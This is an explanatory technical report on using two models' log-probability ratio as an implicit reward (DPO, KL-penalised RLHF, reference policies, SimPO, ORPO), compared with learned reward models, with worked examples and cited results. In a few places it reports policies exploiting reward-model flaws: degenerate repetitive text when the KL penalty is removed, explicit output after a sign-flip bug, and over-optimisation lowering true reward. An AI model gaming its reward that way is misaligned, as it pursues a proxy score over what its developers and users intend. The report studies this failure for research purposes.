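# Log-ratio rewards that use a pretrained base model as the baseline, compared with explicit reward models

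## Background: base models, fine-tuning and reward models

In machine learning, a reward is a number that scores a model's output, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score higher. For language models, including chat assistants, developers have usually used a reward model, a separate network that learns from human judgements which answers people prefer. A reward can also be calculated without a separate scorer, by comparing how probable a response is under an earlier and a later version of the same language model. The more the response's probability has risen between the two versions, the higher the reward. Both approaches belong to the literature on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the field's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, as well as to recent machine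 learning.

### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a response, software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers call a model used this way a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write π(y|x) for the probability that policy π gives response y after prompt x.

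That probability is a product over tokens, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set out in an early OpenAI paper on the method. Suppose the prompt is "What do bees make?" and the response is "Bees make honey", which we can treat as three tokens. The model gives "Bees" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, "make" 0.5 once "Bees" is in place, and "honey" 0.9 after that. The whole response then has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens and their products become vanishingly small, so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

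log π(y|x) = log 0.2 + log 0.5 + log 0.9 ≈ −1.61 − 0.69 − 0.11 = −2.41

Each token's log-probability is at most zero, so a long response tends to have a much lower total log-probability than a short one, regardless of quality. Raw log-probability is therefore a poor measure of how good a response is.

### Pretraining and imitation

Pretraining produces the base model, π_base, by adjusting a network to raise the log-probability of each next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. The model learns a lot about the world this way, but predicting a web page is a different task from answering a request. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, because some web pages are lists of questions.

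In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training the base model on demonstrations, each a prompt with one response to imitate. They keep the next-token objective but usually compute the loss only on the response tokens. This produces the SFT model, π_SFT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations by hired labellers, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Other language models can also supply the demonstrations. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) mention both sources in *NeMo-Aligner*, a paper on Nvidia's training toolkit, and use the other common name for SFT, behaviour cloning.

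Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only to reproduce the demonstrator's tokens. It gives no credit for a different answer that is just as good, and it never evaluates what the model writes on its own. Ouyang and colleagues found that performance on this objective and answer quality can diverge. Their models were overfitting after one pass over the demonstrations, measured by how well they predicted held-out demonstrations, but more passes still improved people's ratings of the responses. The team settled on 16 passes.

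### Preference annotations and explicit reward models

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. A preference annotation records which of two responses to a prompt a person judged better. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but even careful labellers used the scale differently, and scores drifted as the model improved and labellers got used to its new output. Comparisons avoided most of these problems, and in synthetic tests they were almost as useful as absolute scores.

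Human preference judgements are still noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

To get from comparisons to scores, nearly all of this work uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

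P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that a person will prefer the first response. The formula uses only differences, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and comparisons alone cannot determine the zero point. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose one by hand, and shifted their rewards so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

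The formula is a simplification. *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book lists several ways in which real preferences depart from the assumptions behind a single score: they drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be cyclic on complex questions. A single score per response cannot represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

An explicit reward model is a network that outputs this score. The usual construction starts from the SFT model, which already handles language, removes the final layer that produces token probabilities and puts in its place a linear layer with one output. Training then minimises, over all annotated pairs, the loss

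−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the response the annotator preferred and y_l the other. If the network puts the preferred response ahead by 2, the loss is about 0.13; if it puts it behind by 2, about 2.13. Most of the correction therefore comes from pairs that the network has in the wrong order.

Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They had about 33,000 such prompts for training. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfit in a single pass because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so they processed each prompt's pairs as one unit instead. In a cross-validation test, their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose rankings they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of a held-out group 69.6% of the time. The first figure is close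 to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other. That leaves limited room for improvement on such data, although a model that learned the majority view could in principle predict better than any single labeller.

The annotator can be a language model instead of a person. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a later web chapter of the same book, most popular datasets for training directly on preferences now contain judgements by a strong language model, which compares the outputs of other models and selects the preferred one.

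### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, developers can train the policy to produce responses that score well. The standard objective has two parts:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

E is the average over prompts and the responses that π generates for them. The second part penalizes the policy for moving away from a frozen model, the reference policy π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used the SFT model as both the reference and the policy's starting point.

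Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from π. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities everywhere and positive otherwise. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, trained one policy to write cheerful 24-token continuations of passages from novels, and tuned β until the divergence reached 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A typical sample was therefore e^10, or roughly 22,000, times as probable under the trained policy as under the original model.

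In practice, the penalty is part of the reward. Each response receives r(x, y) minus β times its log-ratio, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). Because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, the penalty can be applied at each token, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

The main reason to penalise the policy for moving away from the original model is that a reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. Shen and colleagues write of its "blind spots", which a policy trained to score highly will find. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. For Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty also helped define the task, because their labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. When the researchers removed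 it in a test with an automatic sentiment score, the policy wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

A coding error in the same project separated the effects of the reward and the penalty by flipping the sign of both. Flipping the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but because the penalty flipped too, the policy kept writing natural language while being optimized for the lowest possible rating. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else.

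The KL penalty is popular, but how much it protects against over-optimisation is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy reward, the score used in training, lowers the true reward. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labellers so that the true reward was known exactly. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the true reward rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell. In these experiments, a KL penalty could limit how far the policy moved, and it raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, but it did not measurably raise the true reward at that divergence.

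### PPO, and whose responses the model learns from

Sampling text means choosing discrete tokens, so ordinary gradient methods cannot pass a reward back through the sampled response to the policy. Reinforcement learning algorithms avoid this problem, and most of the early work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in 2017. In each round, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. Another network, the critic, estimates the expected reward at each point in a response. The update makes tokens more probable if they led to a better outcome than the critic estimated, and less probable if they led to a worse one. Textbooks call the critic's estimate a baseline, but the baseline of a log-ratio reward is the reference policy. PPO also keeps updates small by removing the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set proportion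 within a round. This limit is relative to the policy at the start of the round, whereas the KL penalty measures distance from a model that stays frozen throughout training.

As Shen and colleagues describe, PPO therefore uses four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. This arrangement is cumbersome, but it worked. In 2022, labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

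Training of this kind is on-policy, meaning the model learns from responses sampled from its current version. Off-policy training uses responses from elsewhere, such as people, other models or an older copy of the same model. Supervised fine-tuning is off-policy, as is the usual form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to a fixed set of preference annotations without a separate reward model.

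A related problem affects the reward model even when the policy trains on its own samples. If annotators compared only responses from the original model, the policy's outputs become less like the reward model's training data as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues tried to address this by collecting new annotations of the current policy's outputs throughout training. This seemed to help with summarisation, though they warned that variation between runs might explain much of one measured difference. For the simpler style tasks, annotations of the original model's outputs worked just as well.

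In the methods described so far, the log-ratio between two models is a penalty subtracted from a reward that comes from elsewhere. An implicit reward uses the log-ratio as the reward itself. It scores a response y to a prompt x as log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), usually multiplied by a constant, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the later and earlier models assign to the response. If the earlier model gives "Bees make honey" a probability of 0.09 and the later one gives it 0.18, the response earns log 2, or about 0.69, before any scaling. This report examines what developers gain and lose when they use this score in place of a learned reward model.

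## How a ratio of two models' probabilities becomes a reward

A response can become more probable between two versions of a model for many reasons, so the gain doesn't obviously measure quality. The case for treating it as a reward rests on the KL-penalised objective that RLHF already uses. For any reward function, that objective has a single best policy, given exactly by a formula. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy. Rafailov and colleagues based DPO on this rearrangement. The formula is older, and they trace it to work on reinforcement learning for control, including a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal.

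### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt x, with the penalty moved inside the average, the objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, and writing r/β as log exp(r/β) lets the reward move inside the logarithm:

minimise E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the denominator is not a probability distribution, because over all possible responses it adds up to

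Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

and not to 1. Dividing by Z(x), which statisticians call the partition function, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Because log Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference policy, but not on π, training can reduce only the KL term. This term is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Any other policy falls short of it by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*).

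The best policy's probabilities are the reference policy's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled to add up to 1. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference policy towards high reward.

Suppose the prompt is again "What do bees make?", only three responses are possible, and β = 1. The reference policy favours a wrong answer.

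| Response | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref · exp(r) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nectar" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| "Honey" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| "Honey and wax" | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.154, and dividing each entry by Z gives π*. A policy that always answered "Honey and wax" would earn a reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference would be log(1/0.1), or 2.30, so its net score would be −0.30. The unchanged reference policy has no penalty and scores 0.5. The best policy earns an average reward of 1.06 and has a penalty of 0.30, for a net score of 0.77, which equals log Z. With a weaker penalty, the best policy would move further from the reference. At β = 0.5, it gives "Honey and wax" a probability of 0.66.

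The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues for this interpretation, and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) sets out the correspondence: the reference policy is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In this view, the KL penalty not only guards against bad reward models but also turns reward maximisation into fitting a particular target distribution.

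Because the formula multiplies the reference policy's probability, a response with zero probability under that policy keeps zero probability however high its reward. Language models rarely assign exact zeros, but *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the probability of a whole response can be extremely small. With β = 1, a response that is e^50 times less probable than another under the reference policy needs 50 more units of reward to become equally probable.

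### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term looks fatal. Computing Z(x) means summing over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 responses of 100 tokens alone. But Z(x) is the same number for every response to a given prompt, so it vanishes when one reward is subtracted from another:

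r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) )

In the example, the log-ratios −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23 are 1 apart, as the rewards are, because each log-ratio is the true reward minus log Z, which is 0.77.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to this form doesn't limit which preferences they can represent. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, each family of equivalent functions contains exactly one log-ratio.

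Ranking answers by reward requires subtracting the reference policy's log-probability from the best policy's. In the table, the best policy gives "Honey" a higher probability than "Honey and wax" (0.38 against 0.34), even though "Honey" has the lower reward, because the reference policy gave "Honey" three times the probability.

### The DPO loss

The loss for explicit reward models, −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), contains only the difference between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, so the log-ratio form fits straight into it. Writing π_θ for the policy in training gives the DPO loss:

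−log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Computing the DPO loss for a pair of responses takes four log-probabilities, one for each response under each model. Training needs no critic and no new samples. The normalizing term also cancels when annotators rank several responses instead of choosing between two. DPO trains a single network that serves as both policy and reward model, though Lambert warns that people commonly misunderstand it as training a policy without a reward model.

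Training usually starts with π_θ as a copy of π_ref, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If 73% of annotators prefer "Honey and wax" to "Honey", the average loss on that pair is lowest when the gap between the two implicit rewards is 1, the gap at which the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 73% preference. If the annotators are unanimous, or the dataset holds a single label for the pair, widening the gap always lowers the loss. The same is true of explicit reward models, but the KL penalty in their second stage still limits how far the policy moves from π_ref, whereas under DPO the policy's own probabilities change with the reward.

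The gradient of the loss shows what each training step does. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward including the factor β, Rafailov and colleagues obtain

−β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

Descending this gradient raises the preferred response's log-probability relative to the other's. The factor in front gives a pair more weight the higher the other response's implicit reward is relative to the preferred one's. The factor is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.27 when the preferred response's implicit reward is higher by 1, and 0.73 when it is lower by 1. In the paper's experiments, the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

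The loss depends on the assumptions used to derive it, including that the policy can represent any set of probabilities. Real networks can't, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, and adjusting them for one response affects others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example of how this can cause DPO to fail. Three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single adjustable parameter. Increasing it makes the first response more probable and the second less probable. If nearly all the annotated pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO increases the parameter to fit them, which also makes the second response, the best of the three, less probable. The policy's average reward drops below that of the model it started from, even with unlimited and perfectly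 consistent preference data.

Exact optimisation of the KL-penalised objective with the true reward could not produce that result, because the policy can always be left unchanged with no penalty. It is harder to establish how much this happens in large models. Gopalan and colleagues report that a version of DPO with extra variables to absorb the mismatch consistently predicted held-out human preferences better than the original, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside toy cases.

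As a second objection, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods match only if the best policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. That requires the reference policy's bias towards the rejected response, measured in log-probability, to be smaller than the reward gap divided by β. The bee example doesn't meet this condition, because the bias towards "Honey" over "Honey and wax" is log 3, or 1.10, and the reward gap is 1.

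The warning is useful because the DPO loss can keep falling while the policy still favours the worse response. But with exact Bradley–Terry preferences and an unrestricted policy, the DPO loss in the bee example has its minimum at (0.28, 0.38, 0.34), the same policy that reinforcement learning would reach. This makes the claim that DPO then pursues a different objective less convincing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also ends up favouring the worse response in such cases, as the best trade-off between reward and penalty, so their criticism is really of the objective that both methods share.

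### Using the identity in the other direction

DPO starts with a reference policy and preference annotations and solves for a policy. One can also start with two trained models and solve for the reward, which Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe as using the DPO identity "in the opposite direction". In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, they do this with a small model before and after reinforcement learning, then use the resulting reward to train other models.

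Any two models that give every response some probability can define a reward equal to β times their log-ratio. Z(x) then equals 1, and the later model is the best policy for that reward by construction. For example, a model fine-tuned on legal contracts, paired with its base model, defines a reward that is high for text resembling a contract. The fact that two models define a reward is therefore not evidence that it is the reward anyone intended.

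The log-ratio accurately reflects the intended reward only if the later model is near the optimum of the KL-penalised objective for that reward, with the earlier model as the reference policy. Training runs meet this condition only roughly. If training in the bee example stops early, at probabilities of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the log-ratios are −0.41, 0.29 and 0.69. The order is still right, but the gaps are 0.69 and 0.41 when they should be equal. Using the wrong reference policy can also change the order. If the reference model gave all three answers the same probability, the fully trained policy's log-ratios would rank "Honey" first.

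Even when the policy is perfectly optimized, the log-ratio recovers only the reward used in training. If the policy learned to exploit flaws in that reward, the log-ratio is also high for responses that exploit them.

### The unknown scale and the per-prompt constant

Converting a reward to a policy and back loses two pieces of information. One is the reward's scale, because the two models determine only r/β. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1 produce the policy in the table, and so do rewards of 0, 10 and 20 with β = 10.

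This causes no difficulty in DPO, because the developer chooses β and the Bradley–Terry formula converts a reward gap into the probability that annotators prefer one response to the other. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default. At that setting, a reward gap of 1 corresponds to a gap of 10 between log-ratios, so the ratio of the preferred response's probability to its rival's must be about 22,000 times what it was under the reference policy.

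When only the two finished models are available, β is usually unknown, and Feng and colleagues note that it cannot be determined from the models alone. Responses can be ranked without it, but training another model on the log-ratio in effect requires it, because the right strength for the new KL penalty depends on the size of the reward. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust the penalty's coefficient during training.

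The log-ratio also omits the constant β log Z(x), which differs from prompt to prompt. A second prompt with the same reference probabilities but rewards of 5, 6 and 7 has the same best policy as the first, and therefore the same log-ratios. The worst answer to the second prompt, with a true reward of 5, scores −0.77, while the best answer to the first, with a true reward of 2, scores 1.23. We can use log-ratios to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, but not to tell which prompts a model answers well. A single cut-off score for filtering a dataset would also be unreliable, because the same score can correspond to different true rewards on different prompts.

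A log-ratio reward can't be positive for every response to a prompt. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so if the trained model gives some responses more probability than the base model does, it must give others less. Every prompt therefore has both positive and negative scores, unless the two models agree completely. An explicit reward model can learn to score every response to an easy prompt highly if it is trained on absolute ratings, though comparisons alone don't determine its zero point.

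A score of zero therefore means that a response is equally probable under the later model and the reference policy, not necessarily that its quality is average or acceptable. On average, responses sampled from the reference policy score below zero (−0.27 in the bee example) and responses from the later model score above zero (0.30). The location of zero doesn't matter for training a policy, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change which policy is best.

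### Dividing the reward among tokens

The log-ratio of a response splits into one term per token:

β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t β log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) )

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the sequence of tokens before it. Each term can serve as a score for one token. A typical explicit reward model gives a single number once the response is complete and doesn't show which parts contributed to it.

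Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the individual terms mean. Their account uses the value of a partial response, written V*, which is the best achievable average of future reward minus future KL penalty. Before the first token it equals β log Z(x). For a best policy π* whose reward arrives only at the end, each token's term is the change in value that the token brings about:

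β log( π*(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ) = V*(after the token) − V*(before the token)

For the final token, the reward replaces the value that would follow it. Summing the terms cancels the intermediate values and leaves r(x, y) − β log Z(x), the same total as before.

In the bee example, we treat "Nectar", "Honey" and "and wax" as single tokens. We assume that after "Honey" a model either stops, by producing an end marker, or adds "and wax" and then stops.

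| Choice | Under π_ref | Under π* | log-ratio | Value before | Value or reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nectar" | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.77 | 0.77 | 0 |
| "Honey" | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 1.36 |
| Stop after "Honey" | 0.75 | 0.52 | −0.36 | 1.36 | 1 |
| Add "and wax" | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1.36 | 2 |

Starting with "Honey" raises the value from 0.77 to 1.36, because both of the better answers begin with it. Stopping there gets a negative score because a better continuation was available, even though the complete response "Honey" has a positive score. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of score an advantage. It is one of many ways to divide the same total reward among tokens without changing the best policy.

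The subtitle of the 2024 paper describes a language model as "secretly a Q-function". In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the value of taking an action and then acting optimally from then on. A language model's raw scores for the next token, before it converts them into probabilities, have the mathematical form of a Q-function for some reward. As with whole responses, that reward is not guaranteed to be sensible.

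Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the token scores pick out mistakes, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and added two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management one. The token scores changed at the false details and stayed much the same elsewhere, although the training labels were only for comparisons between whole summaries. This was an illustration with a handful of examples, and the team called for a larger study.

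They also tested the theory's implication that searching for a more probable response under a DPO-trained model amounts to searching for one with a higher reward. Beam search looks for more probable responses by keeping several partial responses at each step. With five beams, the model's win rate, meaning how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the dataset's preferred ones, rose by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers took as a sign of over-optimisation.

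A related identity holds for any two models, however they were trained. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, show that the running total of token scores up to some point equals

β log E[ exp( r̂(x, y)/β ) ]

where r̂ is the implicit reward of the complete response and the average runs over the ways in which the reference policy might continue from that point. The total always lies between the average and the maximum of r̂ over those continuations. After "Honey", for instance, the average is 0.48, the maximum is 1.23 and the running total is 0.59.

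The log-ratio is attractive for mathematical reasoning, where developers want to score each step of a solution but labels for individual steps are expensive. Yuan and colleagues trained log-ratio models using only labels that marked whole solutions as correct or incorrect, then used the models' step scores to choose among sampled solutions. This worked better than estimating a label for each step by sampling many continuations, and it used less than 1/38 of the training data.

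The identity guarantees that the token scores are consistent with the model's implicit reward, but not that they are correct for individual steps. Training constrains the total scores of responses in the dataset, and the same total can be divided among tokens in many ways. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that the token scores can therefore reflect formatting or other features that happen to correlate with success.

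Gao and colleagues compared methods on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in step-by-step solutions, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Log-ratio models trained on whole responses had F1 scores of 27.8 and 25.4 out of 100. The score rose to 39.1 when they kept the log-ratio but trained it to predict eventual success from every partial solution. Accuracy at choosing among complete solutions improved much less, from 25.1% and 26.3% to 28.1%. The models trained on whole responses were therefore weak mainly in how they divided the reward among steps, so a log-ratio trained that way is safer to use for scoring whole responses than for finding which step went wrong.

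## What the reference policy does in the reward

An implicit reward is the difference between two models' log-probabilities, so it depends on which model is subtracted as well as the model being scored. In DPO, the reference policy is both the baseline for this reward and the model that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to. Subtracting the baseline removes from the score whatever already made a response likely before training. DPO uses one model for both purposes because it derives the log-ratio from the KL penalty, but different models can be used.

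### Zero point and anchor

A probability-based reward needs a baseline because a phrase can be more probable just because it is more common. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* that "pros and cons" and "cons and pros" mean the same thing, but a language model may give the usual order a higher probability because it appears more often in the training data. If the usual order is 100 times as probable, its log-probability is 4.6 higher, though the phrase is no better. An earlier version of the model probably favors the usual order by a similar amount, so subtracting its log-probability cancels most of the difference. Gu and colleagues use average log-probability as a reward without a reference policy, so they correct for this differently. They present the candidate responses to the model as options in a multiple-choice question and include the probability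 of each option in the score.

With an explicit reward model, the reward model supplies the score, and the reference policy only keeps the policy being trained close to it. When someone uses the log-ratio of two finished models to pick the best of several answers, no training takes place, so the earlier model serves only as the baseline for the score.

To separate the two jobs, suppose a developer trains a new policy π on the log-ratio between two frozen models, with β = 1 and a possibly different model as the anchor:

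maximise E[ log π_later(y|x) − log π_zero(y|x) ] − KL( π ‖ π_anchor )

π is then proportional to π_anchor · π_later / π_zero, by the formula for the best policy. The table applies this to the question about bees, where the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. In the table, π_later is π*, the fully trained policy from the previous section.

| Zero point | Anchor | "Nectar" | "Honey" | "Honey and wax" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
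| π_ref | π_ref | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| None | π_ref | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| π_ref | π* | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

When π_ref is both the baseline in the reward and the anchor in training, training reproduces π*. If the reward has no baseline, the new policy favours "Nectar", the worst answer, because the original model's bias towards it counts twice, once through the anchor and once through π*, which inherited part of that bias. If π_ref remains the baseline but π* is the anchor, the policy moves further in the direction of the reward, and the result is the same as a single run with β = 0.5.

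The zero point also affects how a finished model ranks responses. As the previous section showed, π* ranks "Honey" first by raw probability but "Honey and wax" first by log-ratio. Sampling from the model therefore produces "Honey" most often, while sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest log-ratio tends to select "Honey and wax". With a weaker anchor (β below 0.91), the two rankings would agree, because the reward gap would outweigh the reference policy's bias towards "Honey".

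### How strong the anchor should be

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested these questions in detail on 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old. They started from two SFT models, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, built on Llama 2. They trained both with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with responses from various language models, scored by GPT-4. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to about 800 instructions with GPT-4's own. The score is the model's win rate, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

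The researchers varied β, using each SFT model as its own reference policy. They also measured how often the better response in a validation pair had the higher implicit reward, and how often it had the higher raw probability under the model.

| β | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral / Tulu | Correct by implicit reward | Correct by raw probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before DPO | 7.6 / 8.5 | – | 44% / 44% |
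| 0.1 | 14.0 / 9.4 | 72% / 77% | 50% / 46% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 / 10.0 | 74% / 78% | 51% / 48% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 / 10.5 | 75% / 77% | 54% / 54% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 / 7.9 | 75% / 76% | 61% / 61% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 / degenerate | 77% / 75% | 70% / 68% |

Earlier projects had used β = 0.1 with these models. The best values here were five to ten times lower, but performance dropped sharply just below that range, and the Tulu model broke down at 0.005. A 1.5-billion-parameter model also did best at 0.02, but its scores varied irregularly with β, so the exact optimum is uncertain. Later studies have routinely included low values in their searches.

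At β = 0.1, the implicit reward ranked 72% and 77% of pairs correctly, while the policies' own probabilities did no better than chance (49.5% and 46.2%). DPO had taught the models which responses were better, but mostly by shifting their probabilities relative to a reference policy that favoured the worse response in 56% of pairs. Lowering β, which loosens the constraint to stay close to the reference policy, let those shifts outweigh its bias but barely changed the implicit reward's accuracy.

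Ranking by raw probability was most accurate at β = 0.005, where one model had deteriorated and the other had stopped producing usable text. The accuracy of this ranking is therefore a poor measure of how well a model writes.

Liu and colleagues examined individual tokens to find the cause of the breakdown. With a small β, the probabilities of a few tokens changed drastically, some falling by a factor of about 22,000 on average. The token that ends a response was affected most, which made outputs longer. The KL penalty applies to the response as a whole, so it does not reliably prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

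### Training without a reference policy

Liu and colleagues also removed the reference policy from the DPO loss, leaving β log π_θ(y|x) as the reward. This is equivalent to using a uniform reference policy, which gives every response the same probability. With β = 1, the ideal policy for the bee question would then be (0.09, 0.24, 0.67), which ranks the answers correctly by raw probability. But a uniform reference gives random strings of tokens the same probability as sentences, so it doesn't protect against text drifting away from normal language.

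The Mistral model scored 12.84 when trained without a reference policy and 16.25 when trained with one, each at its best β. Without the reference, its answers averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359 under DPO and 205 for the SFT model. A third version used the SFT model's log-probability of the response without the prompt, log π_SFT(y), as the reference. That reference corrects for how likely a response is in general, but not for how likely it is as an answer to the particular question. The model scored 13.63, and its answers averaged 389 tokens. These results suggest that almost any language model in the denominator restrains length, and that conditioning it on the prompt further improves quality.

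Methods that succeed without a reference policy put something else in its place. The best known is SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024. Its loss is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. Dividing by length does part of the zero point's job, because it removes the tendency of long responses to have low total log-probability. It doesn't remove the advantage of stock phrases. The constant γ is a margin by which the preferred response must lead.

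In DPO, the reference policy sets a separate margin for each pair, because the policy has to favour the preferred response by more than the reference policy does. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tracked this margin while training a 1-billion-parameter model and found that it stayed within a fairly narrow range. They suggest that when training on a fixed dataset, the reference policy may mainly supply a bounded margin, which a constant can approximate. But they plotted batch averages, which would look steady even if individual margins varied widely.

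ORPO (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses to a term that compares the odds, p/(1 − p), of the preferred and rejected responses. The fine-tuning loss, rather than a reference policy, keeps the model close to text like the preferred responses.

*IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

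| Starting model | Before | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, first dataset | 22.9 | 39.0 | 27.0 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, second dataset | 22.9 | 46.6 | 35.7 | 50.7 |
| Mistral Base with SFT | 7.5 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 21.8 |
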